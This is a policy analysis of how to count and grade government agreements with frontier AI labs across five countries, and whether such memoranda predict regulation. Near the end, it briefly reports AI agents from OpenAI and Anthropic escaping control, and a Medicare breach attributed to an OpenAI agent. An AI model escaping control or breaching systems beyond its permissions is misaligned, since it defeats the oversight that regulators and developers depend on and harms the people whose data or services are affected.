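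The announcements often mention safety, but in a different sense from testing agreements. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, calls for educators and public servants to use AI tools "safely". In this sense, a nurse uses a chatbot safely if they know when to distrust its answers. This matters a good deal to patients, and for most Rwandans it is probably more urgent than whether a model can help build a weapon. But neither announcement mentions evaluating Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, so the memorandum provides evidence about Rwanda's plans for using AI and almost none about its approach to the risks of frontier models.

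### A non-binding text and a binding dependence

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, makes the best-argued criticism of the Rwandan agreement in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (2026). Sofi accepts that the memorandum isn't binding but argues that the dependence it creates will be hard to undo. Developers learn to program with Claude Code, using credits that Anthropic pays for, and health officials design their procedures around the company's model. Each decision is reasonable, but enough of them leave important parts of the state dependent on a private company. Anthropic could then raise its prices, retire a model or change how it handles data, and Sofi asks who would have the standing to renegotiate.

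The lack of legal force makes this worse, because leaving becomes much harder for the side that has built on the other's product. On the day of signing, either side can easily walk away. Two years later, Anthropic could still leave easily, but Rwanda would have to rewrite software and retrain staff.

Sofi also objects that no parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the deal. He compares it with clinical trials, where ethics boards protect patients who are not party to the contract between a drug company and a health ministry. He wants disclosure rules for companies that build their products into health or education systems, standard terms on prices and the retirement of models, and some outside review before public institutions come to depend on these products. He would also like the African Union, which endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, to apply that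 work to commercial partnerships.

He avoids treating Rwanda as a victim. He calls its government one of the most deliberate in East Africa on technology and thinks it has calculated that early partnerships will attract more investment. He also expects real benefits for health workers and students.

Rwanda and Anthropic have a reasonable answer to his concerns, though they were not responding to him. Kelly told The New Times that applications would be "grounded in Rwanda's own priorities". The ICT ministry will coordinate their use and ensure that they comply with national data protection rules. Those rules apply whatever the memorandum contains, which partly answers the worry about data. Training also gives the state people who can judge whether a rival product is better, so it would depend on its suppliers much less than a ministry with no programmers of its own.

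This reply does not address prices or the retirement of models. It also does not answer the objection about outside review, because the assurances come from the two parties to the agreement.

Sofi's case also has weak points. He wrote a month after the signing that health procedures "are being designed around Anthropic's model", but Kelly had described uses that the two sides had yet to develop. His account of what the agreement lacks is also hard to check without the agreement's text. His comparison with Huawei, which built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G network, probably exaggerates how hard it would be to switch AI models. Replacing a phone network means replacing equipment on thousands of towers, whereas a well-designed program can often send its requests to a different model after modest changes. Health software would still need careful retesting, because a new model may make different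 mistakes.

His warning is therefore a prediction that Rwanda can act on. If the government keeps its data and code in a form that works with other models, and tries a second supplier before the credits end, it can negotiate from a reasonable position. It can plan for February 2029, when the three-year term ends.

### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI has turned such agreements into a programme, OpenAI for Countries, which it launched in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project to build very large data centres (OpenAI, 2025). The company offers to help a country build data centres domestically, to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture, and to set up a start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI said it would coordinate the work with the US government and described its aim as spreading "democratic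 AI" as an alternative to authoritarian versions. It wanted ten projects in the first phase.

OpenAI's offer to partner governments includes safety, but the company does the safety work itself. It promises to keep improving the security and safety controls on its models, including the physical security of data centres. It says it would like to collaborate on ways for the public to have a democratic say in AI. It doesn't offer the governments a chance to test its models.

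The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would match this with investment in American infrastructure and become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so OpenAI's democratic aims evidently did not limit its choice of partners.

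A sister programme for schools and universities, Education for Countries, followed in early 2026. Its first members were Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and CRUI, the association of Italian university rectors. On the day MDDI signed its memorandum, OpenAI (2026) announced that Singapore was joining and invited other countries to apply for the next group. The company has not said how many of these partnerships are based on a memorandum.

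These programmes seem to produce results. OpenAI reports that more than a million students in Jordan have used an AI assistant for education, and that over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan have completed training. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure use, not learning. In Estonia, OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how AI affects the learning of more than 20,000 students, and has promised to publish the findings. Other governments could use them to judge whether the product is worth adopting.

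When a company makes a similar offer to many governments, a government's acceptance mostly shows that it wanted data centres or AI tools. OpenAI chose the matching names "OpenAI for Singapore" and "OpenAI for Australia". The two governments did not arrive at the same policy independently.

### Who starts an agreement, and when

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that many countries had already approached it for help building something like Stargate. Two weeks later, the company was also seeking partners itself, announcing that Jason Kwon would tour Asia-Pacific to meet governments and potential business partners. Who made the first approach matters less once a company has a standing offer, because the company has already decided most of what a government would be joining.

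Three of Anthropic's five Asia-Pacific offices opened within days of an agreement with the host government. According to Anthropic, its Tokyo office opened in the same week that its chief executive signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced the opening of its Seoul office together with a memorandum on AI safety with Korea's science ministry. In Singapore, the company signed the agreement a day before its office opened.

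There are practical reasons for this. Senior executives fly in for an opening, ministers are glad to appear beside a foreign investor, and reporters are already there. A company that wants to sell to banks and ministries also benefits when the government publicly shows that it trusts the company. In CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, Dale Finlay, who runs Anthropic's business in Southeast Asia, said the Singapore office's big focus was on "go-to-market", meaning sales.

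Anthropic's commercial interest in Singapore doesn't make the safety work a pretence. Singapore's government was among the first from abroad to visit Anthropic, according to Sellitto, and in 2023 the company joined a project for testing AI models that IMDA ran with the AI Verify Foundation. The two sides had a technical relationship for three years before they signed anything that made the news. The office opening explains the date of the October 2026 agreement. Because that date partly reflects Anthropic's sales plans, the agreement is weak evidence that Singapore had just become more worried about AI.

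Commercial ties can also make a safety agreement harder to interpret. More than 1,500 staff at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, already use Claude Code. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round five months later. The state is a customer and part-owner of the company whose models its institute will help to evaluate. There is no evidence that this has influenced any test, and a large investor also has reason to want early warning of a dangerous model. But because a damning evaluation could cost the state money, there is good reason to publish the results. Constantin reports that it is still unsettled what outside evaluators may publish about the labs.

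Company expansion does not explain every agreement. Neither announcement from Rwanda mentions a new office in Kigali, and accounts of the IMDA agreement with Microsoft mention no investment or opening.

The Australian government committed in its National AI Plan to seek arrangements with leading AI and technology companies. It signed a memorandum with Microsoft in April 2026, four weeks after signing one with Anthropic (GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026)). But Microsoft was already investing in Australia before the memorandum. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that the company announced a $5 billion investment in 2023 to expand from 20 data centre sites to 29, and that the new memorandum includes its intention to continue investing.

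## What a count of memoranda measures

The five countries have 16 agreements with frontier labs. That total includes every two-party agreement between a national government body and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, whatever the two sides call it. The date given for each agreement is when it was signed or, if that is not public, when it was announced.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Singapore | Rwanda |
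|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Aug 2024 | Feb 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 | Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | Aug 2024 | Jul 2025 | None | May 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Dec 2025 (two) | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jun 2026 | None |
| xAI | May 2026 | None | None | None | None |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The number of memoranda is not a good measure of state engagement with AI safety. It rose from six at the end of 2025 to 16 by October 2026, but during those months the American center lost two directors and stopped publishing its evaluations.

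Microsoft's agreements with UK AISI and Australia are easy to overlook, because the first had no ministerial ceremony and the second followed Australia's better-known memorandum with Anthropic. The Microsoft memorandum with Australia has the same three goals as Anthropic's: capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe (Australian Government, 2026). A researcher who missed both agreements would count 14 and rank the United States above the United Kingdom instead of level with it.

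### How the rule changes the total

A fairly generous counting rule gives a total of 16. Other reasonable rules give totals from one to 15, and they also change which country comes first.

| What counts | US | UK | Australia | Singapore | Rwanda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agreement with the five labs | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| One per country and lab | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
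| AI safety among the stated aims | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Only documents called memoranda | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Every agreement except Microsoft's | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Announced promise of model access | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Full text public | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Full text public and access promised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind is the only agreement that passes every test in the table. The United States leads easily on access but comes last, along with Singapore and Rwanda, on publication. An honest count could therefore show either the United States or the United Kingdom as the world leader.

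A few of the scores depend on judgment. Rwanda gets a zero for safety because its announcements are about using Claude safely, not about the risks of frontier models. Singapore loses a point for safety because the three pillars MDDI lists for its OpenAI memorandum are applied AI, talent and wider access to the technology. Australia's memorandum with Microsoft gets a zero for access because its stated goals do not mention access.

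The research memorandum between UK AISI and Google DeepMind is the hardest case, because the two sides describe it differently. The table follows UK AISI's description, which does not mention access to models. Google DeepMind (2025) does mention it, and using that description would bring the total for access to seven.

Titles are a poor basis for deciding which documents to count. NIST called its August 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, but called its May 2026 ones only "agreements". Counting only documents called memoranda would exclude three promises of pre-deployment evaluation but include Rwanda's plan for schools and clinics. It would also give the United States, which has testing agreements with five labs, the same count as Australia, which has none.

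Microsoft's place on the list is debatable. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University brief on what companies sell to governments that want more control over their AI, discusses Microsoft mainly as a seller of cloud computing and describes OpenAI as one of the top developers of frontier models. Leaving Microsoft out removes one agreement from every country except Rwanda. Australia and Rwanda then have one each, although Australia's covers exchanges with its safety institute.

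A stricter definition of a frontier lab that excluded Microsoft would also increase the proportion of agreements about adoption, because Microsoft's agreements with UK AISI and Singapore are entirely about safety research. The only other agreement either country has that is entirely about safety research is UK AISI's research memorandum. A looser definition that included Nvidia could have the same effect, since it would add Nvidia's memorandum with DSIT on telecommunications networks. The UK would then have six agreements, more than the United States.

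### Documents, countries and pairs

A government can raise its count by splitting one agreement into two. DSIT and UK AISI each announced a memorandum with Google DeepMind on the same day. If they had put the research terms in an annex to a single memorandum, the UK's count would have been lower by one even though the cooperation was the same.

Trackers of policy events can instead count several agreements as one. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records the American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a single event because the government announced them together. If NIST had published a separate press release for each agreement in different weeks, the same database might have recorded three events.

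Counting countries avoids both problems but loses nearly all the information. Each of the five countries has at least one agreement, so each would score one, and the United States' score would not have changed since August 2024. The five are also in this comparison because they signed something. Testing whether a signature distinguishes engaged states from others would require checking how many states that have signed nothing also test models or regulate labs.

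The best unit is probably the pair of one country and one lab, which gives a total of 15. Splitting a document into several does not raise this total, and counting pairs still distinguishes a government that works with five labs from one that works with a single supplier. But every pair counts equally, "Rwanda and Anthropic" as much as "United States and Anthropic", so a researcher would still have to record what each relationship is about.

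Joint pledges such as the White House accord do not fit this unit because they have many companies on one side. This is another reason to list them separately.

### Renegotiation and expiry

An agreement can change a great deal without changing the count. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026. The United States has seven agreements if the renegotiated versions count as new ones, and five if they replace the originals.

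A revised agreement should replace the original in the count, since a government should not gain points for redrafting. But this rule counts an agreement made under President Biden and its successor under President Trump as one, even though nobody outside the parties has seen either text. A researcher could at least record the date of each known revision, so that readers don't assume that terms announced in 2024 still apply.

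Expiry is harder to account for because few agreements have a known end date. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind and Rwanda's with Anthropic run for three years, but Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI and Australia's with Anthropic have no end date. Without a rule for removing agreements that are no longer active, a count can only stay level or rise.

A count could drop an agreement with no end date after three years without public signs of activity. Under this rule, DSIT's memorandum with Anthropic would stay in the count until at least February 2028, and the company's work on the GOV.UK assistant would keep it there longer, even if the research collaboration with UK AISI had ended. A better rule for a safety count would require public signs of safety work.

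A memorandum still counts as one agreement after part of it has lost its substance. Infrastructure is one of the main subjects of OpenAI's memorandum with the British government, which Peter Kyle announced when he was technology secretary. Meinhardt and colleagues record that OpenAI has since shelved Stargate UK, its big data-centre project in the country, and call the decision a sharp blow to British ambitions. The safety work under the memorandum may be unaffected.

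### Announcements can mislead or disappear

Eleven of the 16 texts are not public, so researchers depend on press releases and news reports for most of the data, which can easily lead to wrong entries. For example, Malay Mail (2026) and TechNode Global both use the phrase "trusted access" to describe Singapore's memorandum with Microsoft. A researcher could read this as a promise of model access, but the two sides agreed only to develop a policy on such access.

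Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic could be miscounted in a similar way. The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* reports that it covers testing and evaluation, but it does not cover early access. "Covers evaluation" and "promises early access" need separate columns, or the agreement would look the same as Anthropic's American one.

A public announcement of an agreement may later be taken down. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes the removal to White House officials, who wanted the announcement down while they finished the executive order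 on testing models' hacking abilities.

A count based on live government pages would have fallen from five American agreements to two that month. Neither article suggests that any agreement had ended, and both report that the center continued to evaluate models. Anyone maintaining such a count should therefore keep copies of the announcements and ask the agency about any page that disappears.

The same officials later told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. This matters more for measurement than the missing announcement, because a journalist can reconstruct a list of signatures from old news stories but not the results of unpublished tests.

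### Which labs a state could sign with

Five agreements could cover every lab or a small minority, depending on which labs are counted. Of the five labs in the first table, the United States has agreements with all five, the United Kingdom with four, Singapore with three, Australia with two and Rwanda with one. Adding Meta, which has none of these agreements, lowers the American share from 100 to 83 per cent and the British share from 80 to 67 per cent.

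These percentages are calculated as if every government could sign with every lab. But xAI has an agreement only with the United States, its home country, and may never have offered one to Rwanda. Anthropic has agreements with all five countries, Microsoft with four, OpenAI with three and Google DeepMind with two. All the companies face the same governments, so how much each company wants such agreements probably explains much of the difference between them.

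A count of memoranda partly measures how actively labs seek agreements with governments. If xAI began signing memoranda as Anthropic has, the count would rise even if officials were no more worried about AI than before.

Singapore's market shows why a lab might approach a government first. The Business Times reports that the country ranks second of 121 in Anthropic's index of Claude use relative to population. Usage is nearly six times what would be expected from Singapore's population. Governments of small countries with few customers may wait longer for an offer, however seriously they take AI's risks.

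### Agreements beyond the five countries

Several other governments have agreements or partnerships that a wider count would have to classify:

- Japan's AI Safety Institute has a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic.
- South Korea's science ministry has a memorandum on AI safety with Anthropic.
- The United Arab Emirates is building a data-centre cluster with OpenAI, with nationwide access to ChatGPT.
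- Greece belongs to OpenAI's programme for schools and universities, as do Estonia, Slovakia, Kazakhstan and others.
- Iceland has a partnership with OpenAI on preserving its language, in which, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, it traded good domestic data for access to the technology.

The agreements with Japan and South Korea would clearly belong in a count of safety agreements, and would bring the number of countries that have signed with Anthropic to seven. The other agreements are about infrastructure, education or language.

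Meinhardt and colleagues found public information on 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involve Stargate, and six are only about education. Meinhardt and colleagues describe their mapping of companies' offers as selective, so the real number may be higher. Some of the 18 overlap with the agreements in the first table, so adding the two totals would double-count them.

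One company's adoption programme has more entries than there are agreements between the five governments and the five labs. A worldwide count of every partnership between a state and a lab would mostly measure demand for data centres and chatbots. Filtering for safety work becomes more important as countries are added.

The labels make such a filter hard to automate, so someone has to read the documents, or at least the announcements, to apply it. The count of 16 excludes Singapore's National AI Partnership with Google, although one of the partnership's aims is a secure AI ecosystem. It does include Singapore's memorandum with OpenAI, which has no known safety work.

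### A graded score

Grading each agreement on its terms would preserve more information than counting the agreements. For example, an agreement could earn up to two points on each of six features, for a maximum of 12. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind and Australia's with Anthropic make good test cases because both texts are public.

| Feature | One point | Two points | UK and Google DeepMind | Australia and Anthropic |
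|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Part of the text | Full text | 2 | 2 |
| Model access | Promised | Promised, with the models and kind of access defined | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | Before release | A fixed period before release | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting | Risks are a subject of exchange | A duty to report, with a deadline | 1 | 1 |
| Budget or staff for safety work | Promised without an amount | Sum or headcount stated | 0 | 0 |
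| Follow-through on safety | One side reports joint work since signing | Outsiders can inspect a dated result | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5 | 3 |

The UK government's text includes "priority technical access" but doesn't define it, so it gets one point for access and none for timing. The point for follow-through is based on what the AI minister told Parliament in March 2026, that UK AISI works closely with the company on serious risks. This is weak evidence, and a strict grader might give zero.

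Australia's memorandum gets the point for reporting because it provides for technical exchanges on risks. It gets zero for follow-through because neither side has publicly mentioned any joint work between Australia's institute and Anthropic since April. One published evaluation of a Claude model would add two points, and it is fair to ask the institute for one.

A difference of two points seems about right for these two agreements. The scoring works less well when an agreement's text is secret. Google DeepMind's American agreement of May 2026 would get one point for access, one for timing, because NIST promises evaluation before release, and one for exchanging information. It would get none for publication, and none for follow-through because NIST's total of evaluations dates from the day the agreement was announced. Its total would be three points, the same as Australia's memorandum, although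 the American center can test unreleased models and Australia has not been promised that it can.

Two changes would make the score more sensible. Publication should be a separate measure, because it shows how well outsiders can check an agreement rather than how much the agreement contains. An agreement with unknown terms should also get a range of scores. The secret American text might define access, set a fixed period, require reports by a deadline and name a budget, which would bring it to eight points. With publication left out of the score, the American agreement would get between three and eight points, the British one three, and the Australian one one.

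The score still mostly measures what the company offers. Only the rows on budget and follow-through concern the state's own effort, and neither published text scores any points for budget. Documents without legal force normally leave money out as a precaution, but without it even a perfect reading of the text would reveal little about how many people the government has assigned to the work.

### Money, staff and tests

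The two biggest signatories compare very differently by budget than by number of memoranda. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because the center also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much.

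Although the two ratios differ, they imply nearly the same British budget, $80 million (eight times $10 million) or $90 million (six times $15 million). The United States has five times as many announced promises of model access as the United Kingdom, but the institute that does its testing has at most a fifth of the British institute's budget. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

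The American figures over time show the same mismatch. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over those years its agreements went from none to five, and the same annual appropriation had to cover more models. The center can reuse some tests from one model to the next, so its workload may have grown more slowly than the number of models.

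Michael Kratsios, the president's top science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources because the specialists it needs can earn far more in industry. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to give it $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million. That would slightly exceed the British budget that the two ratios imply.

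Money is an imperfect measure too. UK AISI pays for research grants as well as tests, so the gap in testing may be smaller than the gap in budgets. In the US, the National Security Agency and other bodies also examine models under the June executive order, and their spending on this is not public. A budget still has at least one advantage over a signature, because a government has to give up something else to pay for it.

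The number of tests would be closer to what most people mean by engagement. But a fair comparison with NIST's 40-odd evaluations would need a British total that defines an evaluation the same way, because one evaluation might be a few days of questions about chemistry and another a long attempt to break a model's safeguards.

Officials may also ignore test results. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic models offline, and the American center seems to have tested one of them only days before the decision. The lab had honoured an access agreement and the evaluators had done their job, but according to Transformer, their findings had little influence on the state's biggest decision about that lab, which depended on a struggle among people close to the president.

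UK AISI appears to do better on this measure. Transformer notes that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation by other bodies, and that its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Some American findings may be classified, so their absence from public reports does not prove that the center found nothing.

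Neither institute has the legal power to compel a lab to do anything, so both depend on consent, whatever their budgets. The European Union can already request access to models by law, and a memorandum would add nothing to that power. A count of memoranda would therefore leave out the EU's strongest instrument.

Australia's case shows that a government can also sign a memorandum before the institution that is supposed to use it is fully set up. Its memorandum with Anthropic of 1 April 2026 names the AI Safety Institute as a partner in technical exchanges. On 25 May, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), about its agreement with the UK, still described the institute as "currently being established". A count of memoranda would have recorded Australia's engagement in full from 1 April.

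### Existing trackers

No published index appears to rank governments by the number of their memoranda with frontier labs. The nearest tools are Digital Policy Alert, which records policy events, sometimes under misleading labels, and a count of commercial initiatives by Meinhardt and colleagues. They use the count to study dependence on American companies and do not offer it as a measure of safety work.

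The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a more promising model. CSET describes it as a collection of more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards, with summaries, thematic tags and, for hundreds of documents, the full text. Its scope includes "other governance documents", so memoranda could fit. But the full text is available for only five of the 16 agreements, including just one of the six that promise access.

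CSET is expanding the archive with teams from several universities, who will help find, screen and annotate documents. A useful dataset of memoranda would need this kind of annotation, with two people grading each agreement separately and a record of where they disagreed. The phrase "priority technical access" would be a good test of whether the graders' instructions were clear.

### Why anyone would still count

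Signatures are dated, usually public, and easy to collect. Budgets are harder to compare, as the two accounts of the American center's money show, and a government can stop publishing evaluations on a few days' notice. A journalist could confirm in an afternoon that Singapore signed with three labs in 2026, but trying to find out how many people its institute employs to test frontier models, and what they found, would take much longer and might fail.

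Outsiders can also learn something from the first safety agreement signed by a state that has no institute, or only a new one. The agreement identifies the ministry responsible and shows that officials have thought about safety enough to negotiate a paragraph on it. It may create the first regular contact between civil servants and people who know what the next model can do. Outsiders probably learned something of this kind from Australia's memorandum, even though the country's institute was still being set up.

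They learn much less from an established testing center's fifth agreement. By May 2026 the American center had been evaluating models for well over a year, and anyone following it already knew that the government wanted access. A record that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined is useful mainly for knowing which companies the center can reach.

Researchers can also use a list of agreements to decide what to ask about. They could send the government in each of the 15 pairs a request like Valliance's, but asking about safety tests and whether the company changed anything as a result.

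## Whether memoranda predict regulation

So far, a government's safety agreements with frontier labs have been a poor predictor of whether it will regulate them. The United States and the United Kingdom have the most agreements, yet in early December 2026 neither had a national frontier law, meaning a statute that places enforceable safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Union has no known such agreements but can fine the same labs. South Korea has both agreements and a law, so signing agreements does not rule out regulation. In most places, the order of events gives little sign that the agreements did much to encourage or prevent regulation.

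### Four explanations

| Explanation | How it would work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Testing teaches officials enough about the models to write a law | Laws follow agreements, and lawmakers cite test results |
| Replacement | A voluntary agreement relieves the pressure for a law | Governments with agreements legislate later or not at all |
| Shared cause | Something else, such as public alarm, leads to both | Agreements and laws follow the same events |
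| No connection | Agreements depend on sales plans and diplomacy, laws on elections and parliaments | One is no help in predicting the other |

The British AI minister's historical argument for building expertise supports the idea of learning. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Parliament created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. UK AISI would be the modern equivalent, and its staff learn partly from models that labs choose to show them. Unlike the factory inspectors, however, they have no laws to enforce.

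A memorandum can take the place of regulation even when both sides act in good faith. A company may agree to a modest promise because it makes a stricter law less likely, and a minister who can point to that promise has less reason to spend parliamentary time on a bill. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the White House accord as a stopgap while President Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

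Widespread public worry about AI could push officials to sign agreements and legislators to write laws, even if neither affected the other. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence of such worry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is only a rough guide to concern about safety, because many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

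A researcher should have to rule out the possibility that memoranda and regulation are unrelated. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Singapore the day before it opened an office there, so the timing may have followed the company's sales plans, which have no obvious link to when a government legislates.

### Who has a frontier law

| Jurisdiction | Safety agreement with a lab | Frontier law in early December 2026 |
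|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Since August 2024 | None; a House bill is under revision |
| United Kingdom | Since February 2025 | None |
| Australia | Since April 2026 | None; the government plans a bill for 2027 |
| Singapore | Since June 2026 | None |
| Japan | Yes, with Anthropic | None; a 2025 AI law has no penalties |
| South Korea | Since 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| European Union | None known | Enforceable since August 2026 |
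| California | None known | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | None known | Passed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | None known | Passed |

South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, although the government promised a grace period before any fines. Parliament passed the act in December 2024, well before the science ministry signed its memorandum with Anthropic, so the memorandum cannot have led to the law. The ministry evidently still saw a use for a memorandum after the law had passed.

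Australia announced a regulator in November 2026 in response to the Medicare breach by OpenAI's agent. It had signed a memorandum with Anthropic that April, so a study that checked only whether regulation follows memoranda would wrongly credit the memorandum and count Australia as evidence that governments learn from them.

The EU adopted its AI Act shortly before the first bilateral memoranda of August 2024, so a lack of memoranda can hardly explain the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

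The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". EU procedure distinguishes a simple request from one made by formal decision, so it is safer to call these requests formal than binding.

The Commission's legal powers have not given it complete information about AI incidents. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report, the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their escaped agents insufficient and demanded more. It sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but her staff had learned of some cases from the press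 (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a legal duty could miss the same incidents as a memorandum.

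The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The code gives companies one way to meet the Act's duties, and companies that decline to sign must meet them some other way. The code therefore depends on the law and does not replace it. Counting the code as an agreement would also move the EU into the same group as South Korea, which has both an agreement and a law.

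### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Once in government, the party signed three memoranda with labs, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. This sequence is consistent with memoranda replacing regulation.

Ministers' stated reasons fit less well with the idea that memoranda substitute for regulation. Asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The government could have held this general view of AI regulation without signing any memoranda.

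In 2024, despite voluntary testing, the House of Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed. According to Computer Weekly, the committee also raised reports that the institute could not access some models.

In July 2026, after the United States had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the same committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that by October the institute again had access to major American models before release. This implies that it had lost that access for a time.

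Two other committees called for legislation that autumn, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published a week after the government's update, recommends an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, *AI & Human Rights*, 2026). The committee was concerned about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. The memoranda barely touch these subjects, so they probably had little influence on its call for a law.

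The second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), builds on the institute's experience. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety. It wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and prohibit a release, and the institute would supply technical evidence.

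This is a kind of learning, since MPs learned the limits of voluntary testing from its use. It also counts against a simple version of replacement, in which a successful institute would make a law seem unnecessary. But replacement could still be influencing ministers, who largely control the timetable for bills.

The best British evidence for learning came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs about a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham attributed his new position to the institute, talks with labs including Anthropic, and conversations with other leaders. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement under which independent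 experts could check developers' work (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

However, the letter arrived just after a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. Tom Ough of the news site UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. If he is right, both learning and alarm influenced Burnham, and no one can say how much the letter would have moved him without the attacks.

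It did not produce a bill, and two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated domestic legislation. ITPro had quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute making a similar complaint, that the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

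### Washington and the states

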